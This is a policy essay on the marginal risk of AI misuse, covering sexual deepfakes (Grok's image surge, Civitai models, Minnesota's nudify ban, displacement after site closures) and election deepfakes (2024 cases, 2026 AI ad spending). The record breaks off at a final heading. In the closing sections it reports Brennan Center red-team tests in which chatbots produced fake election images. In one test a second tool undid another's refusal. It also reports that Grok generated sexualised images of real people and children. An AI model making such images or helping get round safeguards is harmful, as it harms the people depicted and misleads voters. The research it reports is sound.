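Even a careful developer has to decide what to compare its model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. If ten successive models each raised fraud losses by 2% over the one before, no single release would look alarming, but losses would end up about 22% higher. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes judging each open-weight release against the last as a "slippery slope". According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers were still using inconsistent baselines.

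One option is to fix the baseline at a date and publish it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a fixed historical standard as one of two approaches open to developers. The other is to assess what each model adds. A fixed baseline shows how much damage AI has done overall, which a government needs to know when deciding how much to spend on defences. It is less useful for deciding whether to restrict one more model, because that depends on what misusers could already do without that model. The formula separates these two questions by comparing *u* with a world without the AI capability and including the alternatives in *d*.

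*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* favours marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but not where it creates a new one, such as an AI that escapes human control. A new danger has no natural baseline, so total risk is the better measure.

### Missing data

A more practical objection is that the necessary figures are mostly missing. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers disclosed too little for anyone to tell how well their monitoring worked. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* found in November 2026 that most evaluations still didn't systematically compare models with existing tools. Some of the missing data would be easy to get. *MARIA* (2025), a framework for assessing AI without reliable records of the right answers, uses the term "withheld" for information that organisations could obtain fairly easily but don't collect or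 disclose. Its example is an organisation that won't track how accurate its human reviewers are, which makes it hard to tell whether an AI would do worse.

Researchers can still estimate how much AI adds to a particular harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a harm into steps and uses historical rates, past incidents and expert judgment to estimate what each step would look like without language models. It then estimates how much the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to cyberattacks such as phishing and ransomware. The results depend heavily on expert opinion, but anyone who disagrees with a number can find it and change it.

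A decision may not need precise figures. In the fraud example, the payment check removes more harm than the safeguard at any level of displacement, so a government comparing the two by harm removed could decide without measuring displacement, which is the hardest figure to measure. It would still need a rough idea of how much fraud depends on AI and how much of that passes through guarded providers. People who favour the payment check also need evidence that it would stop the 30% it is supposed to stop.

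## Whether restricting the tools reduces sexual deepfakes

Restricting AI tools seems likely to reduce sexual deepfakes, because AI has made them much easier to produce and a company can stop its image generator from undressing people without losing much that its customers need. But Kapoor and colleagues, who judged in 2024 that open models had made the problem considerably worse, saw little hope of controlling models that people had already downloaded. Events since then have tested both views. A popular chatbot made millions of sexualised images before its owner restricted it, the best-known deepfake website closed, and American lawmakers imposed duties on the platforms where the images spread and, in Minnesota, on the tools that make them.

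### From a base model to a victim

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, sort the technologies behind these images into 11 categories, from training data to payment systems. A typical chain has seven links:

1. **Base model.** A company releases a general image generator, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux.
2. **Adapted model.** Somebody modifies a copy to depict a particular person or produce sexual images, and shares it on a hosting site such as Civitai or Hugging Face.
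3. **Nudify app.** A business offers a website or phone app that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, so its customers need no technical skill.
4. **App store or advert.** Customers find the app in a store, through a search engine or from an advert on social media.
5. **Payment.** They pay by card, through a phone payment service or in cryptocurrency.
6. **Sharing.** They post the picture on a social media platform or a site devoted to deepfakes.
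7. **Victim.** The person depicted, usually a woman, may suffer distress, harassment and damage to her reputation. Some victims withdraw from the internet for fear of more.

Many nudify websites rely on services from well-known companies. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 such sites by the news outlet Indicator, which found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them and that 53 let customers sign in with Google. Less is known about which AI models the apps use, because their operators don't say and, as far as Ding and colleagues know, nobody has studied the connection. Until somebody does, it will be hard to tell which developers' safeguards would affect these apps.

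*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) provides the best count of adapted models. It found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, which people had downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022. Of about 2,000 deepfake models examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. Some of the people depicted were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A single user had uploaded 975 of the models.

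These figures show how available the tools are, but they don't measure abuse directly. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", though uploaders had a reason to hide what a model was for because Civitai banned sexual images of real people. One download could also lead to no images or to thousands.

Figures for apps are even harder to interpret. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos or put them in bikinis. According to Ding and colleagues, these apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, part of which went to Google and Apple. Later that year the Tech Transparency Project published a figure of $3.9 billion. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), an opinion piece by a campaigner, presents this as the two companies' revenue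 from nudify apps "such as Grok". But Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, and many of its customers pay for its other features. Including it may explain much of the difference between the two figures, so they are poor evidence that revenue from nudify apps grew.

### Grok's surge

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and owns the social media platform X. Users could reply to a woman's photo on X and ask Grok's account to alter it, and Grok then posted the result in the same public conversation. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that abusers previously had to find a tool, supply a photo, generate the image in private and post it somewhere else. On X they could do all of this with one request.

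xAI rolled out image editing in December 2025. On December 31 Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and interest exploded. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported in the New York Times that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31. It had posted 311,762 in the nine days before.

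The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that researches online hate, separately estimated how many images were sexual.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 from January 1 to 7 | A random 20,000 from December 29 to January 8 |
| What it counted | Sexual images of women | Men, women or children in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual |
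| Method | One AI model found images of women and another judged whether they were sexual; people checked a selection | AI-assisted analysis of the sample, scaled up to all of Grok's images |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million in nine days | 3 million in 11 days |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and extrapolated to the full set of about 4.6 million images. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample had so few of these, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone. TechSpot reports a third count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, which put the sexualised share of Grok's images at 85%.

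None of these totals is a count of non-consensual images. CCDH's definition would include Musk's bikini picture and a picture that a woman had asked Grok to make of herself. If a tenth of the Times' 1.8 million images were non-consensual, Grok would still have posted 180,000 of them in nine days. By comparison, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

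The surge is good evidence that the uplift share for this harm can be very high. Photoshop and nudify apps were available before and after December 31, yet Grok's output rose about 14-fold. Many of the people who used Grok this way had probably never used those other tools.

The surge is weaker evidence that the underlying model was the main cause. Musk's post advertised a feature that xAI had already built, and X made the results free, instant and public. WIRED found that people had also used ChatGPT and Gemini to replace women's clothes with bikinis in photos, but experts on online harassment told the Times that the spread on X was unique in its scale and public nature. A chatbot with the same abilities but no public account would probably have caused much less harm.

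### What the January limits left in place

X restricted Grok in two stages. The first, on January 8, limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, which Conger and colleagues say significantly reduced the number of images. Critics objected that X was charging for the abuse instead of stopping it. Futurism noted that paying users could still use Grok to undress people in images, and that Grok's website still made graphic images for free.

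About a week later, X announced that the account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that Grok would also block images of real people in bikinis where such images are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The limits didn't apply to private use of Grok's app and website.

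Many of the earlier images also stayed online. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on January 15. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's URL could still open it.

Fontana and colleagues provide the main later test. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, and could analyse 50,041 that contained an image Grok had made. An AI model flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have asked for and received a sexual image of a real person. A researcher checked each of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. The user claimed to be the person in the photo in 57 of the confirmed cases, and excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%.

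The January figures of 41% and 65% can't be directly compared with the 3% from Fontana and colleagues, because the January counts included any picture that looked sexual, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases with an explicit request and a real person. They have no comparable data from before the limits and say they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell. The craze might also have faded without any limits. A real fall still seems likely, because the number of images dropped after the first restriction and the account began ignoring most bikini requests, but nobody has measured how large it was.

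The study does show that Grok still made images that X had said it would not allow, despite the safeguard. Confirmed cases appeared throughout the five weeks and peaked at just over 6% of a day's image conversations. The share of abusive requests that Grok blocked is unknown, because the researchers looked only at conversations in which it had produced an image. xAI could calculate this share from its own records, but X had declined the researchers' request for data in late 2025.

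### Consent the model can't see

Sexual images of children are easier for a model to refuse because the decision doesn't depend on consent, although the model may have to estimate the age of the person in a photo. This makes the estimated 23,000 such images that Grok produced especially hard to excuse.

Hosting sites have also enforced rules about children more successfully than rules about adults. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai designed to make photorealistic images of minors, which the site strictly prohibited. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material and was removing roughly five to ten models a month. But it hosted more than 34,000 models of celebrities. Its policy banned sexual images of real people on the site but didn't clearly ban models that could make them. A clear rule and active checking seem to have made a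 large difference, at least on the public site. Private groups can still share models that Civitai would reject. Ding and colleagues also note that image models can sometimes produce abuse material even after developers filter their training data.

The same sexual image of an adult can be abusive or harmless depending on whether that person consented to it. A footnote in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 AI Snake Oil essay originally listed non-consensual intimate imagery as an exception to their rule that safety isn't a property of the model. After a reader on Twitter pointed out that a model can't tell whether anyone has consented, they corrected the footnote and called such imagery "an excellent example" of the rule.

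They changed their explanation after the correction but still thought that refusing all nudes was worthwhile. Users lose relatively little from the refusal, and allowing such images can seriously harm someone who isn't a customer.

Of the 1,526 requests that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, 1,469 concerned somebody other than the user. If we take the user's wording as a guide to consent, refusing all 1,526 would have prevented about 26 abusive images for every legitimate one it blocked. But people can lie about who is in a photo, and some may have had a partner's permission. Refusing all nudity would also block nude images of invented people, which the sample leaves out.

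A developer can block fewer legitimate uses by refusing only to sexualise photos of real people, as X said it would. An artist could then still use the tool to draw an imaginary nude. But the model would have to distinguish real people from imaginary ones, and sexual images from non-sexual ones. The three researchers who checked a sample of conversations by hand sometimes disagreed on both distinctions, so a model will probably make mistakes on them too.

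### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota now requires this kind of refusal by law. House File 1606 forbids anyone who controls a website, app or similar service from letting people use it to "nudify" an image. The governor signed it on May 7, 2026, and it took effect on August 1, with penalties of $500,000 per violation.

Few American laws on sexual deepfakes apply to the tools. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states before Minnesota passed its ban and found that the vast majority targeted people who make, request or share the images. Only five explicitly addressed technology companies. Tennessee's law covers tools *designed* to make such material, which would include a nudify app but probably not a general-purpose chatbot. Arkansas allows its attorney general to sue the developer of a tool that people have *used* to make such material, if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. Minnesota's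 ban applies to a service whatever its purpose. Ding and colleagues interpret it as covering apps and websites but not the AI models behind them, so base models would remain available to download.

xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the ban violates the right to free speech. The technology writer Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudify apps and Grok's part in the abuse but thinks xAI is right about the law. He compares the ban to an earlier Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020. The earlier law applied only to people who shared an image intentionally and without consent, and it made exceptions for uses such as journalism, medicine and education. The new one has no consent requirement. In a second post, *Judge* (2026), Masnick gives an example from the legal expert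 Kathryn Tewson: Grok would break the law if she gave it a photo of herself in a sundress and asked to see herself in a bikini.

Minnesota says its law is narrowly tailored to curb the spread of non-consensual sexual images, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Ban* (2026). On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that he wrote that the legislature had acted "democratically and nearly unanimously" against an undisputed harm, but called the constitutional issues complex.

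The ruling doesn't settle whether the ban is constitutional. According to AI Challenge Watch's case summary, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge relied mainly on the lack of irreparable harm and on xAI's delay in suing until nearly three months after the governor signed the law. He did not discuss which side was likely to win the case. xAI appealed the same day. Masnick expects a higher court to strike the law down, and worries that people would then think courts had approved of the apps.

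Adding a consent requirement would fix Tewson's example, but it would also bring back the problem Narayanan and Kapoor noticed, since a company can't obey a rule that depends on something it can't see. Lawmakers could instead require reasonable safeguards, as Arkansas does, or proof of consent. Hawkins and colleagues similarly suggest that hosting sites could ask for evidence that the person depicted has agreed before accepting a model. Checking consent for a few thousand uploads is much more practical than checking it for every photo sent to a chatbot.

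European measures have also focused on publication. In 2025 Hawkins and colleagues reported that Britain had banned sharing sexual deepfakes but not making them, though the government had signalled that it would criminalise that too. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make AI-generated images identifiable, for instance with watermarks. This does little for a woman shown in a fake nude, which can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake. The EU's Digital Services Act is more relevant, since it requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under that act in early 2026, citing Grok.

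### Where users go when a site closes

People who lose one tool or website can often find another. In 2018 Reddit banned a forum where users swapped celebrities' faces into pornography, and MrDeepfakes launched within about a week. After Civitai banned AI models for generating images of real people in 2025, the news site 404 Media found that users had reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. That is about one for every seven celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban may still have made most of them harder to find.

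The most careful study of this displacement, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), examined the message board 4chan and two unnamed sites after two events in 2025. On April 28, the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime in the United States to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. About a week later, another site, MrDeepfakes, shut down, saying that an essential service provider had cut it off.

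To estimate what would have happened otherwise, the study combined other pornographic sections of each site into a mixture whose activity had closely matched that of the deepfake section before April 28. It then compared this mixture with the deepfake section's actual activity through the end of September.

| Site and section | Average weekly difference from the estimate |
|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more posts, 111 more newly active contributors |
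| Website B, AI-generated images | 103 more posts, 11 more newly active contributors |
| Website B, fakes and celebrities | No significant change |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more posts |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86% asked for a sexual deepfake. Users often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates, so the problem was not limited to famous people after a site best known for celebrity deepfakes closed.

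Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the shutdown mainly moved activity elsewhere. Their data clearly count against a general fall, but moving users can't easily explain the whole increase. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over its seven years, an average of about 134 a week, which is far fewer than the 737 extra posts on Website A alone. The site may have been busier towards the end, and a video posted there isn't equivalent to an image posted elsewhere. But better and cheaper AI tools could also have increased posting in the deepfake sections without affecting ordinary pornography, and that growth would then have appeared in the comparison as an effect of the law. The rise on Website A began in March, before the House vote.

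The study also can't separate the law's effect from the shutdown's. It found no sign that the three sites were taking anything down, and it ended before the law required them to.

### Removing images and cutting off money

Since May 19, 2026, the Take It Down Act's other main provision has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid report. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule, which helps victims regardless of which tool made the image.

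An experiment on X, which Fontana and colleagues cite, suggests why a legal duty might matter. In 2024, researchers reported nude images to X, and it quickly removed those reported for copyright infringement but removed none of those reported as non-consensual within three weeks. X evidently could remove such images, and American copyright law gave it a strong reason to. The 48-hour rule is meant to provide a similar reason to remove non-consensual intimate images.

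The rule applies only after someone finds a picture and reports it, when many people may already have seen it. It also does little to stop people who help others make the images. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of deepfake forums before the duty began, found that users knew the law applied to platforms and people who share images, and that those who taught techniques, promoted tools or requested pictures carried on. The study also warns that relying on one federal agency could lead to selective enforcement.

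The act lets the government seize property used to violate it, and the first websites the government seized under it were CFake.com and SOCFake.com, in June 2026. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* reports that Italian police alerted other countries to the site and that French police arrested a man they accuse of helping to run it. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, with 4 million views a month. The seizure made a large collection harder to reach, but it is not known whether the site's 200,000 registered users stopped or moved elsewhere.

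App stores can act before anyone has made a deepfake. Apple changed its rules for developers in October 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Apple updates App Store rules*). Apps must now actively prevent and remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, according to *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026). Developers who disguise a nudify app to get it through Apple's review can lose both the app and their place in Apple's developer programme.

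About two weeks later WIRED exposed a network of more than 400 connected apps and websites, many of which posed as ordinary services such as language lessons. The network showed some users a hidden tool for making sexual images, and adverts on Meta's platforms brought in customers. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports that Apple removed 19 apps after the investigation. In *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (2026), the software developer Michael Tsai notes that Apple's rules already prohibited these apps, and he doubts that its review process can catch an app that changes after approval. Stricter penalties won't deter many developers if journalists have to find the apps first. Apple has more leverage over a large company with something to lose. In April NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store.

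Payment companies could make the business less profitable. In 2025 the attorneys general of 47 states and territories asked firms including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal to cut off sellers of sexual deepfakes and the tools that make them. Evidence from similar campaigns is discouraging. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research in which sites found other sources of income, and note that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream payment companies withdrew. This pressure may still discourage customers who won't bother to buy cryptocurrency, but neither study measures how many.

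Schools have fewer options. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 report that sexual deepfakes had affected nearly 90 schools and 600 students around the world, and these figures are probably large undercounts. In a survey that Hawkins and colleagues cite, 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Some schools in Australia and South Korea let students keep their photos out of the yearbook. That removes one source of pictures, but classmates can still take their own. Students who opt out also have to give up appearing in the yearbook, while the people who might abuse their photos lose nothing.

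### Casual and committed users

Whether users go elsewhere probably depends on how determined they are. Someone who joins a forum to commission fake nudes will look for a replacement when it closes, but someone copying a joke they saw on X may not. The evidence on forums is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a mainstream chatbot refuses.

Fontana and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate for X. Their 1,526 cases came from 839 users, 669 of whom appeared only once. If Grok had refused every request, and those 669 people had given up while the other 170 all made their images elsewhere, the refusals would have prevented 44% of the images. If half of the repeat users had also given up, and they were typical of that group, the figure would have been 72%. Both estimates depend on guesses about what people would do, and some who appeared only once may have been regular users whose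 other requests the researchers missed.

Account bans alone might prevent many sexual deepfakes. Nine users were responsible for a fifth of the confirmed cases, and X could have banned them without affecting anyone else's use of Grok. They could have opened new accounts or used another tool, but each new account would have given X another chance to detect them.

Coverage is harder to estimate than uplift. Almost all of these realistic images depend on AI, but public conversations on X are only a small part of where people make them. The study does not include Grok's private app, nudify apps or models on people's own computers. Even a perfect safeguard on Grok's public account would not protect a student whose classmate uses one of those instead.

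Minnesota may offer a clearer test than X did in January. xAI told the court it would suspend features for users in the state to avoid fines. If it has, researchers could compare how often schools and victims report new deepfakes there and in neighbouring states, where the features remain available. If reports fell only in Minnesota, that would be better evidence that restricting tools prevents abuse than anything measured so far.

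## Whether the supply of fakes limits election misinformation

Unlike a fake nude, a political fake usually does harm only if it changes what voters believe or how they feel about a candidate, and people had many ways to do that before AI. Making AI tools refuse to produce political fakes will therefore not help much unless a shortage of fakes limits election misinformation. Elections around the world in 2024 and the American midterms of November 2026 offer some evidence on whether it does.

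### The 78 cases from 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not flood the 2024 elections with false images and recordings, though many people expected it to. They checked their prediction in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. WIRED had collected 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections worldwide, and they noted how people had used AI in each case and whether the aim was to deceive. For the deceptive cases, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

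A fabricated clip of a candidate speaking counted as deceptive, but parody, a chatbot's mistaken answer and a campaign's open use of AI to translate a speech did not. By this standard, 39 of the 78 cases involved no deception. Some were clearly useful. A Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages that a clone of his voice read out to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. Four of the other 39 were financial scams using politicians' likenesses, which leaves 35 cases of political deception.

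Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that an editor or voice actor could have made a similar version of each deceptive item for at most a few hundred dollars. One video that WIRED had listed as AI-made in fact featured a hired stage actor. In the best-known American case, a robocall used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to ask people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Every recipient heard the same recording, so an impersonator could have made it about as easily. The Federal Communications Commission fined the person responsible $6 million, and it enforces its robocall rules whether or not the caller used AI.

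Misleading media made without AI, often called **cheap fakes**, were also far more common than AI-generated content. Somebody slowed down a video of Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, an editor cut the word "not" from a clip of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, making him appear to predict his opponent's victory. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a News Literacy Project count, which found that misinformation about the American election used cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh, the ratio was more than 20 to one.

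Among the American fakes, seven were made with ordinary editing for every one made with AI. A perfect safeguard on every AI model would therefore have removed at most 12.5% of them, and less than 5% of those in Bangladesh, even if nobody had switched to ordinary editing. Many people probably would have switched, since ordinary editing is easy. Election fakes therefore seem to have a low uplift share and high displacement, almost the reverse of sexual deepfakes.

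Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, found that few of 70 deepfakes from the 2024 American presidential election were meant to be convincing attacks. The study classified each one by whether it was realistic and whether it flattered or attacked its subject.

| | Attacks the subject | Flatters the subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Realistic** | 11.6% | 10.1% |
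| **Unrealistic** | 34.8% | 43.5% |

The unrealistic, flattering pictures included some that rallied Donald Trump's supporters around P'Nut, a pet squirrel that officials had put down. People were no more likely to use newer AI tools than traditional editing to make the realistic attacks.

### What the counts could miss

Both studies count only fakes that somebody noticed. A fake that fooled everyone wouldn't be in either database, so the most effective ones may be missing. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that WIRED may have overlooked many cases, though they note that a list by the German Marshall Fund has only 133 entries despite starting in September 2023. Counting items also gives a clip that ten people watched the same weight as one that ten million watched.

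The maker's intent doesn't reliably predict the effect. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that busy people scrolling quickly often mistake parody for the real thing. A campaign can also mislead without stating anything false. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, won the presidency after a campaign in which AI-made cartoon avatars gave him a likable image. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that cartoons would have cost a presidential campaign very little without AI. That is true, but counting false statements would still miss some of the ways AI can influence voters.

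The cost estimates are probably about right for a party or a government. But a few hundred dollars may be enough to deter a lone prankster, and an impersonator approached for the job could refuse or go to the police. AI may therefore increase the number of people who can make fakes, even though it adds little to what a well-funded campaign could already do.

### The demand for misinformation

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that the number of fakes matters less than how many people want to believe them. People look for material that fits what they already think, and they check it less carefully when they find it. Some knowingly share false material. People with opposing views are unlikely to believe it, however realistic it looks. An extra thousand fakes would therefore mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans, who already have plenty of such material.

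This would explain why crude material does so well. People who already believe a story about a war can mistake video game footage for a scene from it. If demand is the limit, neither improving image models nor restricting them will make much difference. Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on political polarisation, distrust of the media and two decades of falling revenue for journalism. They don't offer a quick remedy for any of these, and they think people blame AI partly because doing so makes the problem look easier to solve.

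They also point to a long record of false alarms. OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019 partly because it feared misinformation, and the press raised similar fears when Meta released LLaMA in 2023. A bill introduced in the United States in 1912 would have made it a crime to edit photos of people without their consent. This history is a good reason to distrust the next alarm, but a weaker one if the alarm is about tools that can do much more than GPT-2.

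Kapoor and Narayanan think the demand-side argument applies best to polarised countries with close races, where the main parties can already reach voters about equally well. The argument also assumes that people choose what they see, but someone watching a football game doesn't seek out the political advert in the break, and may not have decided how to vote. A chatbot that answers objections might also persuade sceptics whom a fake clip wouldn't.

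### AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns gave the argument a harder test in 2026 by putting AI-made material into paid ads. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, identified these ads from news reports, AI disclaimers and its staff's own checks for AI visuals. It published its first total in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and a larger one in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) provides the October figures.

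| Total published or counted to | AI ads identified | Estimated spending | Average per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | $600,000 |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | $490,000 |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | $620,000 |

The same group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a final figure more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 88% of the spending up to October 11. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republicans view the technology more favourably.

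These totals are minimums, because no federal rule requires advertisers to disclose AI. They also include harmless uses, such as an AI-made handshake in place of stock footage, so $187 million is not a measure of spending on deception. AI ads were a small part of campaign spending. The $19.7 million in May was equivalent to about 1% of the nearly $2 billion spent on congressional and governors' races by then. The two sides spent $463 million on Senate races alone in the two weeks to October 11, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

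Sponsors can now make a fake for almost nothing but still spend an average of around $600,000 per ad to have people see it, which supports the view that reaching an audience is the bottleneck. Campaigns bought airtime as before and sometimes filled it with AI. If a shortage of fakes had been holding them back, cheap AI would probably have reduced what they had to spend. Cheap production may still have changed which ads they chose to run, since AI can show an opponent in a scene that could not have been filmed.

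### The Talarico ads

James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, appeared in several such scenes. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video in which an AI version of him recited social media posts he had written years earlier. The video was labeled "AI-generated", but The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* describes the font as easy to miss.

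A political group called Citizens for Sanity went further and made up his words. According to PolitiFact, a fact-checking outlet, the group posted six ads mocking him over several days, including one in which he seems to call Jesus "a radical feminist". In another, he sings a parody of "Favorite Things" in a dress. The group spent six figures on the campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026).

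Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and talks about God and gender. Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* reports that the monologue was based on real remarks, but that the ad changed some of the wording and removed context. Both descriptions are fair, and the ad is hard to classify as true or false because it mixes real and altered words.

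Paxton could have printed Talarico's quotes on the screen and had an actor read them, as campaigns have done for decades. It is unclear whether the AI version worked better. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave voters with negative feelings about that person even when they know the clip is synthetic. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thought Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotes without AI, because voters on both sides distrust it.

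The spending totals don't show whether the ads work, since campaigns buy them before they know. Ridout warned that, among other effects, candidates might spend their time correcting falsehoods and voters might stop believing anything, but he presented no measurements of either. A campaign or research group could measure effects on voters by running an AI version of an ad in some towns and a conventional version with the same script in others, then surveying voters in both.

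### Makers whom the law can reach

Makers of sexual deepfakes are often anonymous, but advertisers on American television are usually easy to identify. Candidates themselves ran many of the AI ads of 2026. In Georgia, an AI ad from Brad Raffensperger's campaign for governor showed his Republican rivals wildly firing guns in the air, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). In Texas, the Democrat Jasmine Crockett used AI to make a crowd look bigger in one of her ads.

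Election law can impose duties on these campaigns without any change to AI models. By June 2026, more than 30 states had rules on AI-generated media in political advertising, according to the legal guide *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, and the most common kind requires a clear label. Texas has gone further since 2019. The broadcaster KEYT reports that anyone who makes and publishes a deceptive deepfake there to hurt a candidate can be jailed for up to a year. The law applies only to deepfakes published within 30 days of an election, so a campaign can avoid it by running the ad earlier.

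Exceptions for satire create another gap. Axios reports that New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI ad from a Republican campaign for governor because it lacked the required label. The Republican answered that it was satire. A judge can at least look at the finished ad and hear from the campaign, which an image tool can't do.

### What chatbots would make

The Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, tested how AI tools handle election falsehoods between February and August 2026 and repeated some of the tests in October. Ahmed (2026), one of the researchers, describes the results in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. The team first posed as election deniers in chats with six chatbots, using claims from real deniers' social media accounts. All six declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though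 they made some mistakes. Claude correctly explained why one bribed worker couldn't rig an election but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

The safeguards on images, audio and video were much weaker. Every tool the team tested produced convincing fakes, such as a person stuffing ballots into a drop box or an official-looking federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. When the team repeated its image requests in October, three tools behaved differently.

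| Tool | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | Left the watermark out |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic images of election fraud | Made cartoons instead |

OpenAI had also fixed an inconsistency between two versions of ChatGPT. In the first round, the slower version refused to remove a "fictional" watermark from a fake Homeland Security memo, while the faster one removed it on request. By October the slower version refused to make the memo at all, and the faster one drew it as a cartoon.

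Drawing a cartoon is a sensible compromise, because a user can still make a satirical point. But a safeguard in one tool is easy to undo with another. When the researchers asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, the tool from Runway, a video and image company, drew ordinary mail instead. They then gave that picture to Gemini, which replaced the mail with ballots.

The Brennan Center tested which images people could make, but didn't measure how many voters the images would mislead. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that fakes cost little to make without AI, stronger safeguards would reduce misinformation only slightly, since anyone with a word processor can forge a memo. The safeguards could still be worth adding if Ahmed is right that companies could make many of the improvements with modest changes.

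### The invented reporters

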